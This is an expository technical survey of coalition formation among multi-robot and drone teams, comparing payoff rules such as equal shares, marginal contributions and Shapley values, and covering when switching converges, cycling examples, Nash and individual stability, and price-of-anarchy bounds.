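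The first driver to try the new road has a cost of 30 + 11 + 40 = 81, which is 2 less than before, but the extra traffic on the other route's narrow stretch raises the other five drivers' combined cost by 28. The three drivers on that route now have a cost of 93 each. One of them also switches to the new road, which lowers that driver's cost to 92. After those two moves, all six drivers have a cost of 92, and none of them can do better by changing route. The total cost has risen from 498 to 552, although each switch lowered the cost of the driver who made it. If the first driver had counted the cost to everyone, they would have compared the saving of 2 with the increase of 28 and not switched.

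Wolpert and Tumer conclude that a payoff rule can let agents lower total utility by improving their own position, even when their payoffs add up to the total. This happens with both the drivers' costs and equal shares of coalition values.

Equal shares can also prevent a useful move. Robot 1 has a small package worth 4 and would get only half of 6 for helping with the medium package, so it stays where it is and the team misses a gain of 2. An equal share is the coalition's average value per member. When returns diminish, this average is higher than what a newcomer adds, so too many agents may join. When a task needs several agents before it produces any value, the average can be lower than what the last agent adds, and too few join.

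### A gain that the Pareto order blocks

The Pareto order rules out crowding, because the agents already on the task would lose, but it also blocks some moves that would raise the total. Suppose agent 1 earns 9 working alone on a task that would be worth 14 to a pair, and agent 2 earns 1 on another task, for a total of 10. If agent 2 joined agent 1, it would add 5 and give up 1, and the total would rise to 14. With equal shares, each would then get 7. Agent 1 would lose 2, so the Pareto order blocks the move. Under the selfish order, agent 2 would make the move because it would gain 6.

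The pair could solve this with a side payment if their shares were not fixed in advance. If agent 2 handed over 2 of its 7, agent 1 would be back at 9 and agent 2 would still have 5, up from the 1 it earned before.

Every switch that the Pareto order permits raises total utility, provided that the payoffs in each coalition add up to its value. The moving agent gains, nobody else in either coalition loses, and members of other coalitions are unaffected, so the sum of payoffs rises.

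| Move | Total | Selfish order | Pareto order | Marginal order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone on B joins the agent on A | 14 → 10 | Moves, 4 → 5 | Stays, the other agent would lose | Stays, 4 → 0 |
| Agent earning 1 joins the agent earning 9 | 10 → 14 | Moves, 1 → 7 | Stays, the other agent would lose | Moves, 1 → 5 |
| Robot leaves the small package to help with the medium one | 4 → 6 | Stays, 4 → 3 | Stays, the robot would lose | Moves, 4 → 6 |

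The selfish and Pareto columns assume equal shares. The marginal column shows the agent's marginal contribution before and after the move.

### The orders in simulation

How often such moves occur depends on the tasks, so the size of the difference between the orders has to be measured. Lu and colleagues compared their marginal utility order with the selfish and Pareto orders on simulated drone teams, averaging the results over 500 random scenarios. Each task had a value between 5 and 10 and a capacity limit between 5 and 6, beyond which extra drones added no value. They varied the penalty for flying from 0.4 to 1 per cent of a task's value per unit of time.

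Lu and colleagues ran 20 drones on 15 tasks, 15 drones on 10 tasks and 10 drones on 5 tasks. The marginal order gave the highest total utility in all three settings at every flying cost, but it needed more iterations to settle than the other two orders. With 20 drones, adding tasks raised total utility faster under the marginal and selfish orders than under the Pareto order. The researchers attribute this to the Pareto order's strict conditions, which keep drones from leaving for better coalitions. They plot the totals as curves and give no table, so the results support the ranking but the percentage advantage is hard to estimate.

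With only four tasks, the preference orders barely differed. At a flying cost of 0.6 per cent, the total rose until the team had 14 drones and then fell as more joined. Lu and colleagues attribute the fall to the cost of cooperation outweighing the revenue. Their model also requires every drone to work on some task, so when all the tasks are full, a good preference order can only place an extra drone where it does the least harm. If drones could stay idle, one with a negative contribution everywhere would do so, and under the marginal order an extra drone would never have to lower the total in this way.

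The simulated algorithm may also be more restrictive than the order it implements. Before a drone compares two coalitions, the published pseudocode checks that its arrival would raise the value of the new coalition and that its departure would raise the value of the old one. Any move that passes both checks raises the total, but the second check also blocks some moves that would raise it. For example, a drone that adds 1 where it is and would add 5 elsewhere fails the second check, although moving would raise the total by 4. If the experiments ran this version, they probably understate the total that the marginal order can reach.

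### Two moves at the same moment

The identity applies when one agent moves while the others stay. It does not apply when both agents start on A and switch to B at the same time, which lowers the total from 10 to 4.

Each agent correctly calculated its own ΔU as +4, assuming the other would stay. If the moves are taken in sequence, the first changes total utility by +4 and the second by −10, because the second leaves nobody on A. Marginal payoffs can't prevent this. On the next turn, both agents see that A is empty and worth 10, so they may both go back.

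Wolpert and Tumer have a similar example with two routers that each send one packet. A shared link has a total cost of x³ when x packets use it, and each router also has a private link with a cost of 2 for one packet. Each router expects a cost of 1 on the shared link, so both choose it and the total cost is 8. The total would have been 4 if both had used their private links, and 3 if only one had.

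Taking turns, as Yang and colleagues' agents do, prevents this, but a large team doesn't have to be that strict. If C, D, E and F are four different independent coalitions, one agent can move from C to D while another moves from E to F. Neither move affects the other agent's calculation, and the two changes in the total add up. Agents only have to take turns when their moves involve the same coalition, but they need some way of knowing when that is the case.

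### Shared budgets and shared radio spectrum

A shared resource can break the assumption that coalitions are independent.

Yang and colleagues enforce their budget by giving coalitions an infinite cost whenever the team as a whole overspends. A marginal contribution is then one infinite quantity minus another, which is undefined. The identity still holds when the team stays within budget, because the infinite cost never applies.

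The budget restricts which moves are available. Suppose the team can spend 10. Agent 1 could earn 5 on task A and agent 2 could earn 8 on task B, and each task would cost 10. If agent 1 starts first, the budget is used up, so agent 2 can't start task B, and agent 1 would lose utility by going idle. The team stays at 5 when it could have had 8. No switch lowered the total, but the result depended on which agent moved first.

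Sharing radio spectrum can reduce the total more, because a move can lower the value of a coalition that the agent never joined or left. Suppose 12 channels are split evenly among the sites where drones are working. Site A yields 1 per channel, site B yields 2 and site C yields 0.5, and a second drone at any site adds nothing. Drones 1 and 2 are on A and drone 3 is on B, so each of those sites has 6 channels and the total is 6 + 12 = 18. If drone 2 moves to C, each site has 4 channels, B's value falls from 12 to 8, and the total falls to 4 + 8 + 2 = 14.

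Drone 1 adds nothing on A. If it opens site C, each of the three sites has 4 channels, and site C is worth 2. Drone 1 moves because contributing 2 is better than contributing 0. The total falls by 4, to 4 + 8 + 2 = 14. Most of the loss is at drone 3's site, which goes from 12 to 8.

The wonderful life payoff prevents this switch if the agent calculates it from the team's total instead of its own coalition's value. Without drone 1, the other two drones would produce 18. With drone 1 on A, the total is also 18, so its payoff is 0. With drone 1 on C, the total is 14, so its payoff is −4 and it stays on A. However, the drone has to know how its choice affects every site, while the simpler calculation needed information about only two.

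Some effects also appear later. Wolpert and Tumer show that routing current traffic optimally can still be a poor policy over a longer period, because the current load raises later routing costs. A drone that flies to a distant site has the same problem if the trip drains the battery it needs for the next task. Wolpert and Tumer address this by defining the total over the whole period and subtracting everything the agent's action would go on to affect. In their experiments, they could only approximate that set of effects.

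### When payoffs are real money

In most of these systems a payoff is a number inside a program that nobody receives, so the payoffs don't have to add up to the value produced. The sum matters when the robots belong to different companies that expect to be paid.

If an operator rewarded each robot with its marginal contribution, the two robots carrying the medium package would receive 12 in total for a job worth 6. Two drones photographing site A would receive nothing, and the operator would keep the full value of 10.

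An operator that rewards each member with its marginal contribution doesn't take a loss if the coalition's value is submodular, meaning it has diminishing returns. If the members join one by one, the amounts they add sum to the coalition's value. Because returns diminish, each member adds at least as much on joining as its marginal contribution to the full coalition. The marginal contributions therefore can't sum to more than the coalition's value. The reward that Yang and colleagues use, which counts only the best score in each skill, is submodular.

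It would be convenient to have payoffs that add up to the total and also change with it. In the two-site example no such rule exists. If total utility U is an exact potential, agent 1's payoff must equal U minus an amount that depends only on agent 2's choice. Otherwise agent 1's moves would change its payoff and the total by different amounts. Agent 2's payoff must likewise equal U minus an amount that depends only on agent 1's choice. If the two payoffs also add up to U, then U itself has to be the sum of those two amounts:

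U = f(agent 1's site) + g(agent 2's site)

For any function of this form, the total with both agents on A plus the total with both on B equals the sum of the totals for the two allocations that separate the agents. But in the example, the first sum is 10 + 4 = 14 and the second is 14 + 14 = 28. An operator therefore has to give up one of the two properties.

Marden and Roughgarden, in *Generalized Efficiency Bounds In Distributed Resource Allocation*, discuss paying each agent its Shapley value, so that the payments add up to the value produced. They say that games designed this way often have stable outcomes that are nearly optimal. Individual moves can still lower the total, however, because an agent will switch to a task where its Shapley value is higher even if the coalition it leaves loses more than the one it joins gains.

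Lu and colleagues assign Shapley values as payoffs but have the drones move by marginal contribution, which keeps switches from lowering total utility as long as the drones follow that rule. They define a stable allocation by the Shapley payoff, but their proof is about the score used in the marginal order, and the two can favor different tasks. In the example, the drone on B would stay there under the marginal order, but a company that owned the drone and kept its Shapley payoff would rather send it to A.

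Hasan (2026), in *Stable and Budget-Feasible Coalition Formation for Clustered Federated Learning*, designs payments with this problem in mind. In federated learning, each participant trains a shared model on its own data and sends in only the resulting changes to the model. Hasan lets participants form coalitions that each train a separate model, which helps when their data differ too much for a single model. A coordinator earns money from the models and pays the participants. The total utility is the benefit from the models minus the costs of the coordinator and the participants.

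Each pair of participants i and j has a value wᵢⱼ, which may be negative if they are a bad match. A participant's payoff, after its own costs, is the sum of its pair values with the other members of its coalition. When participant i moves from C to D, its payoff changes by

(sum of wᵢⱼ over every j in D) − (sum of wᵢⱼ over every other j in C)

Let P be the sum of the pair values of all pairs that share a coalition. The move affects only pairs that include i, so P changes by exactly the same amount and is an exact potential. The argument requires symmetric pair values, meaning that i is worth as much to j as j is to i. Hasan notes that this potential was already known in the theory of hedonic games. His contribution is to connect it to payments that the coordinator can afford.

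Both members of a pair receive its value, so P is half of what the participants earn in total, and the total utility is 2P plus whatever the coordinator keeps. A move that raises P therefore lowers the total if the coordinator loses more than the participants gain. Hasan gives an extreme case. Two participants are each worth ½ alone and, say, 10 together, but their pair value is −1. Each earns −1 in the pair and 0 alone, so one of them leaves. P rises by 1, and the total falls from 10 to 1, even though the coordinator never pays out more than a coalition is worth. To rule out such cases entirely, the payments to every possible coalition would have to equal its value, which only works if all value comes from pairs and nobody is worth anything alone.

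Hasan tested the scheme on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images for classification, with four participants who held different mixes of images. In each of five randomly generated cases, he trained a model for each of the 15 possible coalitions and compared all 15 ways of dividing the participants to find the exact best allocation under his estimated values.

| Method | Average total utility | Cases |
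|---|---|---|
| Best allocation | 20.72 | 5 |
| Pair payments with switching | 20.72 | 5 |
| Everyone trains alone | 20.12 | 5 |
| Everyone in one coalition | 15.26 | 5 |
| Equal shares, best stable allocation | 21.14 | 2 |

The pair payments led to the best allocation in all five cases, after at most four moves. Equal shares had no stable allocation in three of the five, and participants kept switching in every run of those cases. The figure for equal shares covers only the other two cases, so it isn't comparable with the rest. The test was fairly easy for the pair payments because they mainly had to keep participants apart. The best allocation had everybody on their own in three cases and contained one pair in the other two.

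It did worse when Hasan cut the value of model accuracy to a fifth of its original level. Two cases dropped out because one participant was no longer worth having even alone. In the other three, the best stable allocation fell short of the best possible total by about 4, 18 and 23 per cent. Paying participants more didn't reliably help. When Hasan restored the original value of accuracy and raised the limit on positive pair values fifty-fold, the stable allocation in one case moved away from the best one, which was then worth 18 per cent more.

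Generous payments also left less margin for error in the estimates. Hasan checked the payments against a second, more careful set of coalition values in 92 combinations of settings. In three, the coordinator would have paid a coalition more than it was worth, and two of those used the higher limit.

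## Whether the switching ends

Under equal shares, some participants in Hasan's test never stopped switching. An engineer therefore needs to know which preferences make the switching stop, and roughly how many moves that takes.

### Nash stability and individual stability

An allocation is Nash-stable if no agent would rather be in another coalition or idle. If C is the coalition of agent i, this means that

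C ≽ᵢ D ∪ {i}

for every agent i and every other coalition D it could join, including an empty one. The symbol ≽ᵢ means "agent i likes at least as much as". When agents follow the switch rule and the moves stop, the result must be Nash-stable, since an agent that preferred another coalition would still have a move to make. If no Nash-stable allocation exists, the moves can't stop.

Individual stability, as described earlier, lets members of the receiving coalition block a move. In symbols, no agent i and coalition D satisfy both of these conditions:

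D ∪ {i} ≻ᵢ C

D ∪ {i} ≽ⱼ D for every agent j in D

Gairing and Savani (2015), in *Computing stable outcomes in symmetric additively-separable hedonic games*, call this a veto on entry. They also consider a veto on exit, which lets a coalition keep a member that wants to leave.

In the two-site example with equal shares, the agent on B would gain by joining the agent on A, so the allocation that separates them isn't Nash-stable. But the agent on A would lose and refuse, so the allocation is individually stable. It also has the highest total utility. Jang and colleagues nevertheless chose Nash stability for their robot swarm because an agent that needs no permission only has to announce its move, which takes fewer messages.

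### A chase with no end

Suppose player 1 is worth 3 alone, player 2 is worth 0 alone, and together they are worth 2. Player 1 might be a drone with a good camera, and player 2 a drone with a broken camera and a radio that interferes with player 1's radio. If they form a coalition, they split its value equally.

When the two players are apart, player 2 earns 0 and would earn 1 with player 1, so it joins. Player 1's payoff then drops from 3 to 1, so it leaves and earns 3 again. Player 2 follows, and the total alternates between 3 and 2 as long as the two keep taking turns. Neither allocation is Nash-stable, but the one with the players apart is individually stable because player 1 would veto player 2's arrival.

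The payoff rule causes the repeated switching. Player 2's marginal contribution to the pair is 2 − 3 = −1, so with marginal payoffs it would not join.

Hasan, Gorce and Altman (2014), in *On the Nash Stability in Hedonic Coalition Formation Games*, study another sharing rule. Each player gets what it is worth alone, plus an equal share of the coalition's gain or loss compared with its members working separately. The pair in the chase loses 1, so player 2 would get −0.5 and wouldn't join. They prove that a Nash-stable allocation always exists under this rule with two or three players, but give a counterexample with four. In it, player 1 gains from pairing with any of the others, while players 2, 3 and 4 lose by grouping without player 1. A trio that includes player 1 still gains a little, so a third player always wants to join player 1's pair. Player 1 then leaves the trio to pair with the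 player left out, and the remaining two split up.

They also show that a stable allocation always exists if the payoffs in a coalition may add up to less than its value. Such stability is easy to achieve, because an operator could pay every group so little that no agent would give up working alone, and the resulting allocation might be useless.

Checking in advance whether a stable allocation exists can be hard. In *Single-Agent Dynamics in Additively Separable Hedonic Games*, Brandt, Bullinger and Tappe (2022) study games in which each agent assigns a number to every other agent and values a coalition by the sum of its members' numbers. They prove that deciding whether such a game has a Nash-stable allocation is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on all large cases. This holds even if the agents use only two numbers, one for friends and one for enemies, as long as an enemy lowers a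 coalition's value by at least as much as a friend raises it.

Even when a stable allocation exists, the agents may never reach it. In an example from the same paper, agent 1 likes agent 2, agent 2 likes agent 3, and agent 3 likes agent 1, each with a value of 1, and all other values are 0. Suppose 1 and 2 are together and 3 is alone. Agent 2 leaves to join 3, then 3 leaves to join 1, then 1 leaves to join 2, and they are back where they started. If agent 3 had moved first, it would have joined 1 and 2. Each agent would then have been with the one it likes, and none would have moved again.

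### Moves that always raise something

With marginal payoffs, every switch raises total utility, so the team can never return to an earlier allocation. Since there are finitely many allocations, the switching must end. The same argument works for any preferences under which some function of the allocation rises with every move. Under the Pareto order, that function is also total utility. For equal shares, when a coalition's value depends only on its task and size, it is the potential P described earlier, so the moves end even though some of them lower total utility. The argument doesn't apply to the chase because players 1 and 2 are worth different amounts alone.

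Counting allocations gives a very loose limit on the number of moves, since 20 drones that can each choose one of 15 tasks or stay idle have 16²⁰ allocations, about 1.2 × 10²⁴. The minimum gain per move can give a much tighter one. If all coalition values are whole numbers, each move under the marginal order raises the total by at least 1, so a team that starts idle and can reach a total of at most 100 makes at most 100 moves.

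With equal shares, the number of moves has a limit that doesn't depend on the size of the payoffs. Ackermann and Röglin (2008), in *On the Convergence Time of the Best Response Dynamics*, credit the idea to Ieong and colleagues. If a payoff depends only on the task and the number of agents on it, there are at most nm different payoffs, apart from the payoff for being idle. If each payoff is replaced by its rank from worst to best, agents still prefer the same moves, because only the order matters. The potential is now a sum of n ranks, so it can rise by at most n × nm. Each move raises it by at least 1, so the agents stop after at most n²m moves. For 20 drones and 15 tasks, that is 6,000.

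No such limit applies once payoffs depend on who is in the coalition. Gairing and Savani study games with symmetric pair values, which use the same payoff rule as Hasan's scheme. Every improving move raises the sum of payoffs, so a Nash-stable allocation always exists and the players always reach one. But finding one is PLS-complete. PLS is a class of problems where the goal is a solution that no small change improves, and it is easy to check whether a small change improves a given solution. A complete problem is at least as hard as any other in the class, so a fast method for it would also settle several old open questions.

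This result also applies to the marginal order. If there are as many identical tasks as agents and a coalition is worth the sum of its pair values, an agent's marginal contribution is the sum of its pair values with the other members, which is its payoff in Gairing and Savani's game. So there is no known fast way to find a stable allocation in every such case, even with a central computer.

Limiting who can team up with whom doesn't necessarily make this easier. *Hedonic Games with Graph-restricted Communication* (2016) considers agents that can only form coalitions connected by communication links. The problem remains PLS-complete even if every link connects to one central agent, so that only one coalition can have more than one member.

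Switching can also be slow. Brandt and colleagues show that in these symmetric games the number of moves may grow exponentially with the number of players, even when coalition members can veto entry. Gairing and Savani prove that stable allocations are easy to find when members can veto exit. Two agents with a positive pair value then never separate once they share a coalition, since either would veto the other's departure. As a result, an agent may be unable to leave for a task where it would add much more.

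The switching can take exponentially many moves only when the pair values differ greatly in size. Suppose 20 agents have whole-number pair values between −10 and 10. There are 190 pairs, so the total value of pairs that share a coalition lies between −1,900 and 1,900. Each move raises this total by at least 1, so the switching ends within 3,800 moves. An engineer who rounds the values to a sensible precision is unlikely to see exponentially many moves.

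### Agents that avoid crowds

Jang and colleagues' approach doesn't need a potential. Their framework, GRAPE (Group Agent Partitioning and Placing Event), requires that on any given task no agent ever prefers more co-workers to fewer. Agents must also care only about the number of co-workers, not who they are. Their preferences may otherwise differ, for instance because some agents are closer to a task than others.

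A team of n agents can provably reach a Nash-stable allocation in at most n(n + 1)/2 moves. The proof starts with a team that has already settled and adds one agent.

1. The newcomer joins the coalition it likes best. That coalition now has one member too many, and every other coalition is the same size as before.
2. Only members of the coalition it joined can have become dissatisfied. If one is, it leaves for the coalition it likes best, and the first coalition returns to its old size.
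3. The members who stayed behind were satisfied at that size before, so they still are. The newcomer chose the coalition expecting it to have one more member, so it's even better off.
4. The extra member is now in another coalition, and the same thing may happen there.

An agent that has moved doesn't move again. It chose its coalition when that coalition had the extra member, and the situation can't become worse for it than that. Each agent therefore moves at most once, which makes at most n moves when the team has grown to n agents. Adding the agents one by one takes at most

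1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2

moves, or 210 for a team of 20. If a robot joins 20 others that have already settled, they settle again within 21 moves.

In the proof, agents join one at a time. Jang and colleagues apply the same limit to their algorithm, in which all agents may move from the start, and to teams that start from a random allocation, but the proof doesn't establish the limit for either case. Milchtaich (1996), in *Congestion Games with Player-Specific Payoff Functions*, had already proved that with this kind of preference a stable outcome always exists and some sequence of best moves leads to one from any starting point, but that other sequences can cycle.

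Ackermann and Röglin give a family of such cycles, and the smallest has three agents. The payoffs below follow their pattern. A third agent on any task would reduce the payoff of every agent there to 0.

| | Alone on A | Sharing A | Alone on B | Sharing B | Alone on C | Sharing C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Agent 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 |

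No agent prefers to have more agents on its task. Suppose agents 1 and 3 start on task A and agent 2 on task B, and they take turns in the order 1, 3, 2, each making its best move.

| Turn | Move | Mover's payoff | Allocation afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent 1 leaves A for B | 1 → 2 | 3 on A, 1 and 2 on B | 6 |
| 2 | Agent 3 leaves A for C | 3 → 4 | 1 and 2 on B, 3 on C | 7 |
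| 3 | Agent 2 leaves B for C | 1 → 2 | 1 on B, 2 and 3 on C | 6 |
| 4 | Agent 1 leaves B for A | 3 → 4 | 1 on A, 2 and 3 on C | 7 |
| 5 | Agent 3 leaves C for A | 1 → 2 | 1 and 3 on A, 2 on C | 6 |
| 6 | Agent 2 leaves C for B | 3 → 4 | 1 and 3 on A, 2 on B | 7 |

After six moves, which is n(n + 1)/2 for three agents, the team is back at the start. With the same turn order it repeats this cycle forever, although the allocation with every agent on its favourite task is stable and worth 12. If the agents take turns in the order 1, 2, 3, they settle after two moves. If they all start idle, each takes its favourite task and they settle at once. The risk of cycling comes from starting with an allocation left over from before the tasks or payoffs changed.

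If the next agent to move is chosen at random from those that want to, the switching ends with probability one, because the agents will eventually follow one of Milchtaich's short sequences by chance. Ackermann and Röglin prove that in their circular games the expected number of moves grows no faster than the square of the number of agents. For the general case they conjecture, with support from simulations, that there is no polynomial limit. An engineer can get the n(n + 1)/2 guarantee by starting all agents idle and letting each one in only when those already in have settled.

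Switching also always ends when agents differ only by a fixed cost for each task, such as travel. *Congestion games with player-specific constants* shows that these games have a potential when each agent picks a single task. With equal shares of a value that depends on size, the potential is P minus all agents' travel costs to their current tasks, and switching ends whatever order the agents move in. The three agents in the cycle don't fit this case because they lose different amounts from sharing a task. When another agent joins them on A, agent 1 loses 3 and agent 3 loses only 1.

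Crowding aversion also excludes many jobs that need a team. A robot beside a medium package earns nothing alone and 3 with a partner, so it prefers to have a partner. Jang and colleagues have to treat tasks that require a minimum number of robots separately.

### Choosing at the same time

The arguments so far assume that one agent moves at a time. GRAPE gets the effect of taking turns without a rota or a shared file. Each agent keeps its own copy of the allocation, together with a counter of how many times that copy has changed and a random number between 0 and 1 drawn at the latest change. It then repeats the following steps:

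1. If it hasn't yet checked its current copy, it looks for the coalition it likes best. If that is strictly better than its own, it enters its move in the copy, adds 1 to the counter and draws a new random number.
2. It sends the copy, the counter and the random number to its neighbours and receives theirs.
3. It keeps the copy with the highest counter. If two counters are equal, it keeps the one with the higher random number.
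4. If it has taken over somebody else's copy, it goes back to the first step and checks whether it still wants to move.

Suppose the agents in the two-site example receive marginal payoffs, and both are on A and decide to leave for B. Each now has a copy of the assignment, with the counter at 1, in which it alone has moved. If agent 1 drew 0.3 and agent 2 drew 0.8, both keep agent 2's copy. This discards agent 1's move and leaves it alone on A, which is worth 10, so it stays. The total is 14, instead of the 4 that two simultaneous moves would have produced.

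In a large team, many agents may change their copies of the allocation at once, but only one copy survives, and every change in it was a move by a single agent. Agents don't need a direct link to every other agent, as long as a message can get from any agent to any other through intermediaries. Because a change may have to pass through several agents before everyone has it, Jang and colleagues multiply their limit on the number of moves by the number of links between the two agents that are furthest apart. Agents that can contact only one neighbour at a time need more rounds but send less in each.

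The random numbers also prevent the agents from following a fixed order like the one that keeps the three-agent cycle going, because they decide between simultaneous moves. The time limit remains in doubt, though, because Jang and colleagues derive it from the proof in which agents enter one by one.

### Agents that remember

Saad and colleagues guarantee that the switching ends by having each player record its past coalitions and value them at 0. Their Theorem 1 states that the switching ends from any starting allocation. The proof is that every switch leads to an allocation the players have never visited, and there are finitely many allocations. Proposition 2 states that the final allocation is Nash-stable.

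These results can't hold for every payoff rule, since the two players in the chase have no Nash-stable allocation to end in. How the results fail depends on what a player's history contains, which the paper describes in two ways. The definition includes every coalition the player has been part of, while the algorithm adds a coalition only when the player itself leaves it.

In the algorithm's version, the players start apart. Player 2 leaves its place alone and joins player 1, so its history contains {2}. Player 1 then leaves the pair, so its history contains {1, 2}. The players are now back in their starting allocation, and this repeat contradicts the proof. Player 2 can join again because it has never left the pair. Player 1 can then go back to being alone because it has never left {1}; player 2 joined it there. The switching therefore never ends.

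The proof works if each player's history contains every coalition that player has been in. A player then moves only into coalitions that are new to it, so each move must produce a new allocation. Each of n players can belong to 2ⁿ⁻¹ different coalitions, so there are at most n × 2ⁿ⁻¹ moves. For 11 players, this limit is 11,264, compared with 678,570 from counting allocations.

But the final allocation is now stable only because of the history. Suppose the players start apart, with a total utility of 3. Player 2 joins player 1, which then earns 1 but would earn 3 alone. Player 1 stays because it has been alone before and so values being alone at 0. The total falls to 2. If the players start together, player 1 leaves, player 2 can't follow, and they end apart with a total of 3. In both cases, one of them would still move if it went by its true payoffs.

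This is a problem with the rule in general. The same chase can't happen with the payoff function that Saad and colleagues use for data collection, where a coalition of one player is worth nothing and an agent never abandons sources that only it serves. But they write that their algorithm can accommodate other ways of dividing the value, and the proof doesn't depend on the one they chose.

No published version of this objection seems to exist, though an example in a later paper comes very close. Hasan, Altman and colleagues (2012), in *The Coalitional Switch off Game of Service Providers*, apply the theorem to mobile phone companies that save energy by sharing base stations and switching some off. They conclude that remembering past coalitions always produces a Nash-stable allocation. In their worked example, three companies start alone, with savings of 0.752, 12.524 and 3.036, and share the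 savings of any coalition equally. The companies end up in a single coalition that saves 17.129, or about 5.7 each. Company 2 would save more than twice as much alone, and Hasan and colleagues note that it could do better but is not allowed to leave because it has been alone before.

The table beside the example doesn't contain that entry because it lists only the coalitions that each company has left. Company 2 never left the coalition containing only itself, since company 1 joined it there. With the history in the table, company 2 would go back to being alone, company 1 would follow, and the switching would start again. According to a footnote, the rule is valid only if all the players agree to it, and companies with their own profits at stake have little reason to agree.

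*A Game-theoretic Approach Towards Collaborative Coded Computation Offloading* (Ng, Lim and colleagues, 2021) uses the same argument for devices that lend computing power to servers for part of a reward. It sets the payoff for a past coalition to minus infinity instead of 0, so even a device that is losing money cannot return. The text again describes a history of every coalition a device has joined, but the algorithm records only those it leaves. The history may matter little in this model. If all devices are equally powerful, each gets an equal share of a fixed reward minus its own costs, so their payoffs differ only by fixed costs and the switching ends even without a history.

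Memory is still useful for stopping the switching. If one operator owns all the robots, it doesn't matter that robot 1 would earn more elsewhere, because those earnings exist only in a formula. A limit on the number of rounds, which Yang and colleagues use, is a simpler way to stop. Saad and colleagues have players clear their histories from time to time when the sources move or change, which would restart the switching in a chase.

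A related idea is to change agents' preferences instead of restricting their moves. *Causes of Stability in Dynamic Coalition Formation* (Boehmer, Bullinger and Kerkmann, 2022) considers agents that resent a member who leaves their coalition and value its company less from then on. If each departure took 1 off what player 2 gets from being with player 1, the chase would end after one round, since player 2 would gain nothing by following. Boehmer and colleagues prove that resentment ends the switching in a wide class of games, provided that no agent ever joins a coalition it likes less than being alone. Without that condition, an agent in a terrible coalition may keep moving to less bad ones, and they don't know when resentment is enough to end the switching.

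### Coalitions that can refuse a newcomer

A veto on entry blocks some of the moves that keep a cycle going. In the three-agent cycle, agent 2 would refuse agent 1 on the first turn, because sharing B would cut agent 2's utility from 4 to 1. But if every agent strictly dislikes sharing a task, no coalition would accept a new member, and a team that started idle would never put two agents on the same task. The veto is more useful when agents like some of their possible partners.

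Brandt and colleagues prove that switching with a veto on entry always ends if all friends count the same, however much the values for enemies vary. The result doesn't cover agents that are indifferent to some of the others. In their example, agents 1, 2 and 3 keep following one another, and the veto doesn't stop them because none of them minds being followed. The proof relies on a fact about coalition sizes and doesn't require every move to raise total utility.

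Suppose an agent leaves a coalition of p members for one that has q members once it has joined. The sum of the squares of all coalition sizes changes by

(p − 1)² + q² − p² − (q − 1)² = 2(q − p)

That sum always lies between n, when every agent is alone, and n², when all are together. The differences q − p over any sequence of moves, however long, therefore add up to between −n(n − 1)/2 and n(n − 1)/2, so agents can't keep moving to smaller coalitions forever.

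Now let x be the value of a friend. The agent that moves gains at least some smallest amount δ. Each of the q − 1 members who receive it gains x, since they would have refused an enemy. Each of the p − 1 members it leaves behind loses at most x. The sum of all payoffs therefore changes by at least

δ + x(q − p)

A single move can lower the sum of the agents' utilities. Suppose friends count 1 and enemies −1, and an agent shares a coalition with two friends and two enemies, all of whom like it. If it leaves to pair with another friend who likes it too, it and its new partner each gain 1, but the four left behind lose 1 each, so the sum falls by 2. Over k moves, though, the sum rises by at least kδ − x·n(n − 1)/2. The sum has an upper limit, so k does too. With the values above, k is at most 5n(n − 1)/2, or 225 for ten agents.

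Unlike in the earlier results, the total can fall during the process, but it must still rise in the long run. For Nash stability, by contrast, deciding whether a stable allocation exists is NP-complete under the same friend-and-enemy preferences.

*Reaching Individually Stable Coalition Structures* (2022) shows that when coalition members can veto new entrants, switching ends if agents care only about the size of their coalition, and each has a favourite size and likes others less the further they are from it. *Individually Stable Dynamics in Coalition Formation over Graphs* (2024) considers agents that can only group along the links of a network. The most restricted preferences it considers guarantee that switching ends if the network has no loops, but not if it has one.

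When a team's tasks change, its agents have to settle into a new allocation, preferably without everyone moving. Frank, Novaković and Romen (2026), in *Stability Under Valuation Updates in Coalition Formation*, study this for agents that value a coalition by adding up their values for its other members. The problem is to find a stable allocation close to the old one after an agent changes its values. It is NP-complete for both Nash and individual stability, even when each pair of agents values each other equally. With equal values, the switch rule still leads to some stable allocation, but no fast general method is known for finding one that keeps most agents where they are.

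## How far a stable allocation can be from the best one

When the agents stop switching, they are in a Nash-stable allocation, but a team may have several of these with very different total utilities. In an earlier example with two agents and two tasks, one stable allocation was worth 11 and the best allocation was worth 17. An engineer usually can't predict which stable allocation the agents will reach, so the useful number is the total utility of the worst one.

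### The price of anarchy

The price of anarchy is the total utility of the worst stable allocation divided by the highest possible total:

price of anarchy = (lowest U(Π) over all stable Π) / (highest U(Π) over all Π)

The ratio equals 1 when every stable allocation is also a best one. Researchers usually look for a guarantee, which is a lower limit on the ratio for a whole class of problems. Many papers use the inverse, so a price of anarchy of 2 in those papers is a ratio of one half here.

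The price of stability uses the best stable allocation instead of the worst. With marginal payoffs it is always 1, because an allocation with the highest total is stable. In the two-site example with equal shares, the only stable allocation puts both agents on A, so both ratios are 10/14, or about 71 per cent.

### Why marginal payoffs guarantee half

*Nash Equilibria in Competitive Societies* (Vetta, 2002) proved that, in a broad class of games, every Nash equilibrium has at least half the best possible total utility. For coalitions with marginal payoffs, the proof assumes that a coalition's value is submodular and never falls when an agent joins.

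Let C₁, …, Cₘ be the coalitions in a stable allocation Π, and O₁, …, Oₘ the coalitions in a best allocation Π*. Let vⱼ be the value of a coalition on task j, and uᵢ agent i's payoff in Π.

1. Adding agents never lowers the value, so vⱼ(Oⱼ) ≤ vⱼ(Cⱼ ∪ Oⱼ).
2. Now start from Cⱼ and add the missing members of Oⱼ one at a time. Because returns diminish, each adds at most what it would have added by joining Cⱼ directly. Therefore vⱼ(Cⱼ ∪ Oⱼ) ≤ vⱼ(Cⱼ) + the sum, over every agent i in Oⱼ but not in Cⱼ, of [vⱼ(Cⱼ ∪ {i}) − vⱼ(Cⱼ)].
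3. Each term in that sum is the payoff agent i would get by switching to task j. The allocation is stable, so the term is at most uᵢ.
4. Add up the inequalities for all the tasks. Each agent belongs to at most one Oⱼ, so U(Π*) ≤ U(Π) + (u₁ + … + uₙ).
5. With diminishing returns, marginal contributions add up to no more than the coalitions are worth, so u₁ + … + uₙ ≤ U(Π).

Together these give U(Π*) ≤ 2U(Π), so a stable allocation has at least half the best total.

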